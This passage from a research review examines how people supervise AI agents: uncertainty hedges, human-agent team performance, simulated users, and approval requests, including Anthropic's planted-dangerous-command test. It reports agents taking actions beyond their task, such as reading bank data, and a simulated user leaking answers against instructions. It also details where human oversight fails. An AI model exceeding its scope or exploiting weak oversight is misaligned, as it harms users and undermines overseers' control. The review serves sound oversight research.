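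More caution helps when the AI is wrong half the time, but it may not help when the AI is more accurate. A first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 when the AI was right. If those differences are real and stay the same, hedges added at random would do more harm than good once the AI is right more than about 70% of the time.

### Doubts about an action

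*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the experiment closest to supervising an agent, which used a puzzle. A person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI sees 24 similar-looking pieces but not the pattern, and the person can't see which piece it picks. If the person asks for the pink spiral piece and two pieces match, the AI may place the wrong one and report that it placed the pink spiral piece. The 210 participants viewed recorded turns from these games and said how they would respond.

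With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements and couldn't distinguish them from right ones (AUROC 0.50). Poelitz and colleagues then added a precise description of the chosen piece to the messages, and an expression of doubt wherever the piece was wrong. With these messages, participants accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones. They detected errors about as well as people who could see the board.

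A real agent can't express doubt in exactly the places where it is wrong. In another condition, the same expressions of doubt appeared where the AI's uncertainty was high, but that uncertainty was only weakly related to whether the piece was wrong (AUROC about 0.55). Participants deferred to these doubts without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Only the placement of the doubts differed, so this is the clearest evidence that a signal has to be accurate to help.

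When the available pieces included confusing alternatives, the AI's error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but its stated uncertainty barely changed. A ticket-booking agent with the same weakness would report about as much uncertainty when choosing between two trains with nearly identical names as when the names were clearly different.

Participants still made many mistakes when every wrong placement carried an explicit doubt and no right one did. They accepted more than a third of the wrong placements and rejected about a quarter of the right ones. If people responded that way to 1,000 actions by an agent that is right 98% of the time, they would stop about 13 of the 20 wrong actions, along with about 255 right ones. They would probably become less suspicious of such a reliable agent, but the experiment couldn't show this, because participants judged recordings and their choices had no effect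 on the game.

### Words, numbers and highlights

Small differences in wording can change how people respond. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. They relied on 4% of answers after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". They relied on 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so part of the difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" may be chance.

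People mostly agree on roughly what "likely" and "unlikely" mean, but they agree less on "possible". Some people take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, according to research reviewed in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026).

People may also misjudge why a system hedges. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, just over half of the participants who saw hedges thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was trying to seem human or avoid liability, and people who believe this have little reason to check the answer.

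A number is more precise than a phrase, but the user still needs to know what it refers to, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues. If an agent reports that it is 80% sure before it buys a train ticket, the uncertainty could be about the date, the payment or the choice of train. "I can't tell whether you want to return on the 11th or the 17th" is probably more useful than any percentage.

More detail about uncertainty doesn't always make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given a word a lower probability.

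The shading made people agree with the AI more often. The scores for reasoning steps made them do fewer web searches and open fewer links, perhaps because the scores seemed like a substitute for checking. No display reliably improved accuracy. The three displays used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether the level of detail or the quality of the estimates caused the differences.

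Word-level marks may work better when they show people where to make a change. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which suggests that software developers benefit when marks correctly identify code that is likely to need repair.

### Having something better to do

Recognising a doubtful answer doesn't help someone who can't give a better one. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose whether to keep it or use an AI's. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. These numbers were well calibrated.

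People who saw the confidence scores used them sensibly, switching to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. But their final predictions were no more accurate than those of people who saw no scores. With only nine people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

There is also a good reason to expect little improvement. If a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. On any group of questions, therefore,

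AI's accuracy − person's accuracy = share where they disagree and the AI is right − share where they disagree and the person is right

Participants were right 65% of the time on average, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The AI was more accurate than participants at every level of its confidence, so people who kept their own prediction when the AI was unsure would have done better, on average, by using the AI's.

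Steyvers and colleagues found the same problem. Participants chose the model's answer on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the uncertainty phrases to the model's confidence improved participants' judgement of the model, but not their own answers.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants could look up answers to the medical questions. People without the AI got 74.2% right, and nearly all of them searched the internet. In the group whose AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, people reported doing their own search on 34% of the questions where the AI hedged and 23% of the others.

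A user can tell a computer-using agent which Saturday they meant, but may know no better than the agent what a button on an unfamiliar site does. In that case the user needs another option, such as a way to cancel.

### Before the action

None of these experiments varied when the signal arrived, so the case for an early signal rests mainly on the fact that a warning after payment comes too late. The census experiment does show that people can use confidence scores before they see a result. Half of the participants had to decide whether to leave a case to the AI without seeing its prediction, and they used the scores about as well as those who saw it. A user deciding whether to let an agent go ahead with a task is in a similar position.

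However, an early signal may be less accurate. *Last Step Matters* (2026) argues that an agent's uncertainty early in a long run can't predict whether the run will fail, and reports the same pattern for three ways of asking the agent for its confidence. Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, found that estimates made before a coding agent started work tended to separate successes from failures better than a review afterwards, though the difference wasn't always significant. Developers therefore have to test how well early estimates predict failure for their own agent.

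The user also needs time to react. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw hedges such as "It's not clear, but" spent about 23 seconds longer on hedged questions than on the others. A computer-using agent can click several times in 23 seconds, so it has to pause after expressing doubt. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people supervising agents that operate the screen, the suggestions for better designs included 25 mentions of wanting the agent to ask before deciding without critical information, and 14 of wanting more time to judge whether its choice matched the person's values. The study didn't test whether such pauses prevent errors.

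### Too many warnings

An agent that often says it is unsure may teach users to ignore these warnings, just as people stop reading repeated approval requests. It may also make them less willing to use the agent. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where half the answers contained a hedge, first-person hedges lowered participants' wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant called it "very non-committal". Participants still responded to the hedges, but eight questions are too few to show what happens after months of use.

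The usual reply is that people don't ignore warnings that are rare and specific, and there is some evidence for this. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), people worked with an agent that moves around a simulated environment. They trusted it more when it communicated at suitable moments than when it never did, and they found it more useful and efficient than a version that communicated constantly. These ratings don't show that people caught more errors. The experiments with well-placed doubts in puzzles and marks on code give more direct evidence that specific warnings help, but neither tested whether people keep paying attention for longer when warnings are rare.

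Rare warnings also need a signal that is good at telling failures from successes. Otherwise most of the warnings will be false, as *CURA*'s alarms would be for a very reliable agent.

But the agent can't rely on users to doubt its work unprompted. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with a coding agent whose work contained silent errors. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error and gave a rating. Their confidence didn't become noticeably better calibrated in a second round, even after they had seen how their first solutions performed.

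## Whether a person and an agent together do better than either alone

A person and an agent together may do worse than one of them alone if the person misses errors that the agent doesn't report, or keeps overruling a good agent. To tell whether working together helps, a study has to compare the person alone, the agent alone and both together. It also has to measure time and effort, since people usually use agents to save both.

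### Which comparison matters

Studies of agents often report only that the pair beat the agent alone, which shows little if the person is better at the task. Suppose an agent books 50% of trips correctly and its user would book 90% correctly. If the user ignores the agent and books every trip, the pair beats the agent by 40 percentage points, although the agent contributed nothing. Beating the person alone shows equally little if the agent is better at the task.

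Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, therefore distinguish human augmentation, where the pair beats the person alone, from synergy, where it beats both. They illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
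| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI made people 14 points better at spotting fake reviews, but the AI alone would have done better than the two together. The bird task is the only one in which people and the AI together did better than either alone.

Users don't always need the pair to be more accurate than either alone. Someone who gets the same success rate with a fifth of the work still benefits. The law may also require a person to take part, which rules out using the AI alone.

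### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

That average result compares the pair with the better of person or AI (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with the person alone, the pair gained 0.64 on average, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' summary that teams do worse than "either alone" is inaccurate.

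Results differed greatly between tasks. The pair did 0.27 worse than the better partner alone when people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 better when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance because it is based on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered even more. The pair gained 0.46 when the person was the stronger partner and lost 0.54 when the AI was. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

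These experiments resemble a user judging an agent's proposed purchase. They are less like a user handing over the clicking and typing, because only three of them divided the task between the person and the AI in advance.

They also predate current agents, and most of the AI in them wasn't generative. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 papers and found a similar pattern. A person and AI together outperformed the person alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outliers. Results on both measures were better in experiments where the person and AI divided the work, although other features of those experiments could explain this.

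AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The analysis also leaves out preprints, so it lags behind the newest models. Both analyses choose the better partner by its measured score, which favours a partner that scored well by luck. They therefore probably exaggerate how far the pair falls short of the better partner alone when the two partners perform about equally well.

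### A three-way test on the web

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes all three comparisons with an agent that operates a web browser. The agent highlights and explains its next action, then carries it out unless the person objects within five seconds. The person can also pause the agent and do some steps by hand, which the agent takes into account when it resumes.

Three of the researchers served as the users on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites. They used two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

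| | Success | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 |
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 |
| Person with Llama | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 |

With GPT-4o, the person did 15.2% of the steps, and the pair did better than either alone. But the gain over the person alone was only six percentage points, which is fewer than two of the 27 tasks. The users had also designed the system, and Huq and colleagues warn that the order in which people tried the modes may have affected the comparison.

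The choice of baseline matters for the Llama results. The person's help raised the agent's success rate by 77 points, but the person would have succeeded more often working alone.

The saving in effort is much larger than the gain in success, but effort is measured in steps rather than time. People have only five seconds to object to each suggestion, so they have to watch every one, and the step count doesn't include that attention. For the employees who wanted to leave their agent running and do something else, CowPilot might be more work than the 1.14 steps counted. Huq and colleagues want a later version to identify the few steps that need watching. A follow-up, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), used 400 sessions with real users to train models to predict when a person will step in. Agents that anticipated this raised users' satisfaction by 36.8%, though users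 didn't necessarily complete more tasks.

### Help from a simulated user

Hiring people to supervise hundreds of runs is expensive, so many researchers have a second language model play the user. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI this way on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research on the web and in files. The simulated user commented on the agent's plan, answered when the agent asked for help, and gave a final answer if the agent had none.

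Magentic-UI, running on GPT-4o, completed 30.3% of the tasks alone. When it could ask for help from a simulated user running on a stronger model, o4-mini, it completed 42.6% and asked in 4.3% of tasks. When the simulated user was no more capable than the agent but had a human-written plan for each task, it completed 51.9% and asked in 10%. The simulated user's knowledge of the task therefore helped more than a stronger model did.

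The rise of more than 20 points in success can't be attributed solely to the questions asked in every tenth task, because the informed user also commented on the plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. It also revealed the answer, against its instructions, in about 6% of the tasks where the agent gave the final answer. People working alone score about 92% on GAIA, far above even the better pair. The pair did better than the agent alone, but how much human time this would take is unknown.

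*RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the user knows nothing extra. It gave 101 command-line tasks to coding agents built on 11 frontier models. In one mode, the agent received the complete instructions at the start. In the other, a scripted user gave them bit by bit, made corrections and decided on requests for permission. Overall pass rates were about the same. Conversation by itself apparently didn't improve the work, at least compared with giving complete instructions at the start, which real users rarely do.

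### Collaborative Gym

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents working with simulated and real users. The agents planned trips, wrote overviews of related research and analysed tables of data. They used search tools, code and a shared editor instead of operating a computer through its screen. The person and the agent could each act at any time, without taking turns.

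In the simulated tests, GPT-4o played a user with hidden preferences and knowledge. Agents working with this simulated user often failed to deliver anything within the 30-step limit, but the work they did deliver tended to be better than what they produced alone. Among delivered travel plans, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.577 alone to 0.682 with the simulated user, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.591 to 0.667. If undelivered plans count as zero, Claude's average still rises, from 0.57 to 0.64, but GPT-4o's falls from 0.52 to 0.49.

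In the tests with real people, 99 participants with relevant expertise or a practical need worked with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, 50 for each of three tasks. Every session produced a result because the participants made sure of it. They preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's result for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of research overviews.

The autonomous agent had only the person's opening request, while the collaborative agent could also learn what the person wanted along the way. A preference for the collaborative agent's results is therefore unsurprising, especially for holidays. The preference does show that the extra information reached the agent and improved the results. But no one did the tasks without an agent, so the study can't show whether a person and an agent together do better than the person alone.

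The collaboration was often clumsy. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the real sessions and 80% of the simulated ones. Agents worked without reporting progress or summarised their actions wrongly. In 40% of real sessions, agents lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question the user had already answered. Participants were least satisfied with the research overviews, rating the experience 3.06 out of 5, because they had firm ideas about how to organise the papers and had to give instructions step by step.

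### What simulated users leave out

A simulated user reads the hundredth plan as carefully as the first. A real user may answer hurriedly between meetings, approve plans out of boredom, or see a hotel and decide to go somewhere else. Mozannar and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the value of human feedback because a real user can step in at any time. That would be true of an attentive user, but an inattentive one might add less than the simulation did.

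Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured part of the difference between simulated users and people. They had 451 people take the simulated user's place in 165 customer-service tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users gave more details at once and complained less. When GPT-4o played the user, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%.

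Even the real participants were acting out a customer's request from written instructions. They couldn't really change their minds and had no money at stake.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated an agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Replacing the model that played the user changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. In Collaborative Gym, real people delivered a result more often than simulated users because they persisted.

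### Preferences, private knowledge and the right to decide

A person can improve the result without catching any error. When 12 people tried Magentic-UI, they mostly edited its plans to add their own preferences. One wanted a restaurant search to begin with questions about budget and diet. While looking up aquarium prices for another, the agent assumed that the user didn't live in Washington state, and the user had to correct it because even a more skilled agent couldn't have known where they lived.

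Benchmarks with one correct answer mostly don't measure how much a person helps by knowing what they want. Their instructions already contain everything the agent needs, so the person can help only by adding skill. This may explain why people with their own preferences helped in Collaborative Gym, while the scripted user in *RealCLI*, who had nothing to add to the full instructions, did not.

A person also contributes the authority to approve actions such as payments, even when the agent would have made the same choice. *HAS-Bench* (2026) counts a run as safe if the agent takes no protected action without the required approval. On 35 tasks involving protected actions, human participation raised the share of safe runs by an average of 26.9 percentage points. An agent with no one to ask can be safe only by not taking the action, so the figure measures respect for the user's authority more than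 better judgement.

### Whether the contribution lasts

In CowPilot, the person was far better than the agent, and the 2024 meta-analysis found that combining the two helped in such cases. The best agents now complete about 90% of short desktop tasks, so a person may no longer do better than the agent on those. Agents still finish fewer than half of the tasks that take hours, and a person has more to add there. None of the agent studies above repeated CowPilot's three-way comparison with a current model.

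The closest result with a stronger model is about answering questions rather than taking actions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from over 420 people and from GPT-5-mini. The questions covered knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. Using stated confidence to choose between the two answers gave 69.3%.

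The possible gain was limited from the start. If a is the AI's accuracy and k is the share of its errors that people would get right, a perfect choice between the two answers would reach

a + (1 − a) × k

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so k was about 29% and the ceiling about 78%. The actual gain was much smaller because the AI's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, so it didn't indicate when to use the person's answer. If the AI reached 95% and k stayed the same, even choosing perfectly between the two answers would add only 1.4 percentage points.

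Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions where it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But their accuracy rose mainly on questions the AI got right, by 17.4 points. On those it got wrong, the 5.3-point rise could be due to chance. The participants were not specialists, who might catch more of the AI's errors.

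A person and an AI may do better together than either alone if they make different mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how their errors must relate for the pair to do better, and reports that current models don't naturally meet them on forecasting benchmarks. Prompts meant to make the models err differently from people had little effect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from a mathematical model. A person and an AI together do better than either alone only while the AI is good enough to help but not yet good enough to replace the person. That range of ability narrows as the two share more of the same information. An agent that can read its user's email and calendar already has some of what only the user used to know, so it may need to ask less. But it can't look up a preference that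 the user forms only on seeing the options. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect user review to remain important because people's idea of a correct result can change while the agent works.

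## Experiments on stepping in while the agent acts

A person who changes their mind halfway through a task, or spots a mistake, has to act while the agent is still working. If q is the share of runs in which the agent attempts a problematic action, and d is again the person's detection rate, the share of runs in which such an action goes through is

q × (1 − d)

A designer can lower q by guiding the agent before it starts, or raise d by helping the person notice and stop problematic actions. If 30 runs in 100 contain a problematic action (q = 0.3) and the person stops a third of these actions (d = 1/3), 20 go through. Either halving q or doubling d would cut this to 10, but so far lowering q looks easier.

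### Fewer problematic actions, but not better corrections

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising a computer-using agent, with 48 people working on live websites. They describe each strategy by its delegation structure (how the person and the agent divide the work) and its engagement level (how much the person takes part while the agent runs). For example, the person and the agent might divide the work by agreeing on a plan first or by settling each action as it comes up. CowPilot, which gives the user five seconds to object to each action, requires far more engagement than an agent that asks for approval of its plan and then works alone.

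The strategy affected how often users faced problematic actions more reliably than whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but users of those strategies weren't correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it was visible. Users didn't rate any one strategy best on every measure.

One reason may be that a plan leaves out most of the details. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single step.

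People may still have watched better after seeing a plan, despite this result. Suppose 15 of 30 problematic actions are obvious and users stop 60% of them, while the other 15 are subtle and users stop 10%, for an overall rate of 35%. If plan review then prevents ten of the obvious ones, users stop only 22.5% of those that remain, even though they watch as well as before. Fewer problematic actions also leave fewer chances to measure corrections, which matters in a study of 48 people.

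Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings suggest that whether people stepped in also depended partly on whether they could tell, during the run, that their judgement was needed.

### When a plan looks better than it is

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examined the effect of involving users when an agent plans a task and when it carries out the plan. The study had 248 participants and six everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking a flight and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulated environment, using software tools instead of the screen.

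Users who took part could repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution, which improved the results. But taking part didn't make them better at judging when to trust the outcome. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort, lowered users' confidence in their own decisions, and made the plan worse on some tasks.

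Plans seem to protect users in one of these studies and mislead them in the other, but the two measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted problematic actions, while He and colleagues compared people's trust with the outcome. A user might cross a doubtful ticket shop off the plan, which prevents one error, and then watch the remaining steps less closely because the plan now looks sound. The plan would then lower both q and d. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

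### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Supervision is harder on a website designed to mislead the user. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, researchers built 16 sites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings. They could pause a recording, and the researchers counted letting it continue as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

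In the paper's figures, people avoided the manipulation more often when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone in ten of the 16 tasks, and less often in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it either way. On average across the 16 tasks, the share who avoided it was 72% when people worked alone and 85% when they supervised the agent. The paper overstates this result when it says that supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 tasks.

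Even this gain may have little to do with the supervision, because it is measured against people working alone. When the researchers tested Operator alone, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other five tasks.

| Manipulative design | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that Operator avoided alone (average) | 90% | 98% |
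| Box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

The good results in the first group are probably due mostly to the agent. The other five tasks test the supervisors better, and the manipulation succeeded in almost half of those attempts. Only about 11 people did each task in each arrangement, so one person changes a rate by roughly nine percentage points, and the lower rate for registration may be due to chance.

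Supervisors did better partly because they often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This helped them avoid manipulations they hadn't recognised. The experiment didn't penalise them for ending a task, but a real user who did so would be left without tickets.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Four participants admitted they had looked only at the product the agent chose, and two had looked only at the browser tab it opened. One accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the site and realised the bags might be too small. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone.

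Participants' narrow attention was also split between two panels, one showing the agent's plan in text and the other its actions. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. The display didn't explain the agent's choices, so 13 participants had to guess its reasons. Working out what the agent was doing took some of the effort that participants could have spent examining the website.

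### Approving one command at a time

Confirmation requests avoid part of this problem, because the agent waits for an answer and the person knows where to look. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on such requests. The experiment involved a coding agent, so people judged commands rather than clicks on a screen.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. They rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

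Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the reviewer both had to approve a command, they would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the reviewer stopped alone. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so people who approve requests this way are a poor second check.

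The testers' rate also fell as they saw more requests, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. In the train-ticket example, a confirmation request for the $400 booking was worth making at a detection rate of 14% but not at 5%.

These figures need some caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the reviewer the default. It also chose which commands counted as dangerous, which may have favoured a reviewer it had designed to block them. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer or the testers would have blocked in this experiment.

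The testers also had little reason to be careful, because they were working in an environment built for a study, with none of their own files at risk. They may have reasonably assumed that nothing they approved could do much harm. A developer whose only copy of a project was on the machine would probably read more closely. But even if developers caught four times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would catch only 54%.

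The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between those who saw it early and those who saw it late. If people who approve requests quickly also get through more of them, the late group would contain more careless testers from the start. Repetition is still a likely cause, but showing the same person several dangerous commands over a session would test this better.

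### Approving actions described in plain words

No independent group seems to have repeated Anthropic's experiment. The closest comparison, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The assistant acted through software tools, and each request described the action in plain words.

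Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, participants approved or rejected every action. In the second, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. In the third, participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

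| Arrangement | Requests per person | Total time, including setting rules | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% | 66.8% |

In the second arrangement, the model referred every excess action to the participant, but participants approved almost half of them. The reviewer in Anthropic's experiment could block commands itself. An equally accurate reviewer that can only refer commands to a person may therefore prevent much less harm.

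Standing rules did worst, although they were meant to settle decisions in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the run. They then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. This rate is high partly because people who had chosen "never" for an action saw no requests for it. But that selection can't explain why more excess actions went through overall. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that the risky cases were already under control. Some of the difference may also come from recruitment, since Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended.

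An approved excess action isn't always a mistake. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, 88% of the participants who had to decide on every action themselves approved the call. Many users would welcome such a call, and by approving it they extend the agent's scope. Excluding the airport call, these participants still approved 32% of the excess actions, including some permanent deletions of an old work timesheet.

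Yan's participants stopped about 60% of the excess actions when they approved each one, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped 14% of the dangerous commands. At first sight this is odd, because the commands were more dangerous. Several differences between the experiments could explain it:

- Yan's participants read what an action would do, while the testers had to work this out from a command.
- Seven of Yan's 18 requests were excessive, but each tester saw a single dangerous command among what could be dozens of ordinary ones.
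- The testers were trying to get coding work done, and Yan's participants had nothing to do except supervise.

No one has varied these conditions separately. If the second explains much of the gap, Yan's 60% is too optimistic for everyday use, where harmful requests are probably far rarer than two in five. Participants in that study also had no money or data at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes.

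### Habit, attention and hidden risk

**Habituation** means that people respond less to something as it repeats. Anthropic's testers fit this description, and so do the people in *Options, Not Clicks* who used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests. But frequent approval isn't proof of habituation. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a careful user approves the other 99. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of requests to approve an action. This suggests that they think harder about plans, though the gap could also arise because a plan gives people more to disagree with. Planting a dangerous request, as Anthropic did, is a better way to tell carelessness from good judgement than measuring approval rates.

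A designer can reduce habituation by asking less often, or make a habitual click less dangerous. *Options, Not Clicks* tested the second approach with a system called ConLeash. Clicking "Always Allow" in ConLeash permits only actions within a stated limit, such as files in one project folder, while the same click in the ordinary version allowed the tool without any limit. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash. Someone who clicks without reading therefore permits less, although an action within the limit can still be wrong.

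**Divided attention** can make people miss an agent's actions even when they are trying hard to follow them. The participants who switched between Operator's two panels were motivated to follow both but couldn't, so they missed actions. Asking them fewer questions wouldn't have helped much. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* recommends a display that puts the agent's reasons next to the matching part of the web page. This might have helped them, but the researchers didn't test it. An agent that pauses before a decision removes the time pressure, but the person may still look only at the option the agent has chosen.

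The third difficulty is that **a risky moment may not look risky**. Paying full attention to a request doesn't help much if it shows a command instead of the command's effect, a problem in 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Describing the effect is only a partial fix. Yan's requests described it, but people still let the assistant read their private messages 35% of the time when they had to approve every action.

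The danger may also come from a step the agent skipped. Accepting terms and conditions takes an ordinary click, and the only sign of a problem may be that the agent didn't scroll down first. A product that asks for approval only before making payments or sending messages wouldn't ask before that click.

These three problems need different remedies, which helps explain why more involvement doesn't reliably make people better at stopping errors. Each added request draws the person's attention to one action, but it also increases the number of requests they have seen and distracts them from whatever else they were watching. The benefit depends on whether the action needed a person's judgement and whether the request makes that clear.

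### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to step in when it fails, but people kept up their skills and their sense of what was going on by doing that work. As automation improves, they become less prepared for the rare occasions when they have to step in.

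In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents. They argue that supervising an agent for long periods weakens the abilities that supervision requires, including critical judgement and knowledge of the task. For example, an employee who no longer files expense claims may forget the company's rules and then not notice when the agent breaks one. A new employee who has always left the claims to an agent may never have learned the rules.

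This is a position paper, and its evidence on lost skills comes largely from other uses of automation and AI. The experiments on agents lasted about an hour at most, which is too short to show whether people lose skills. But they do show that attention can lapse much sooner than skills could fade. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people checking a coding agent's work became more alert after a visible failure, but seemed to lose that alertness after one correct task. Bainbridge's argument is also weaker for some of the tasks that computer-using agents do. For example, a person who stops clicking through calendars loses little skill and still knows which date they wanted.

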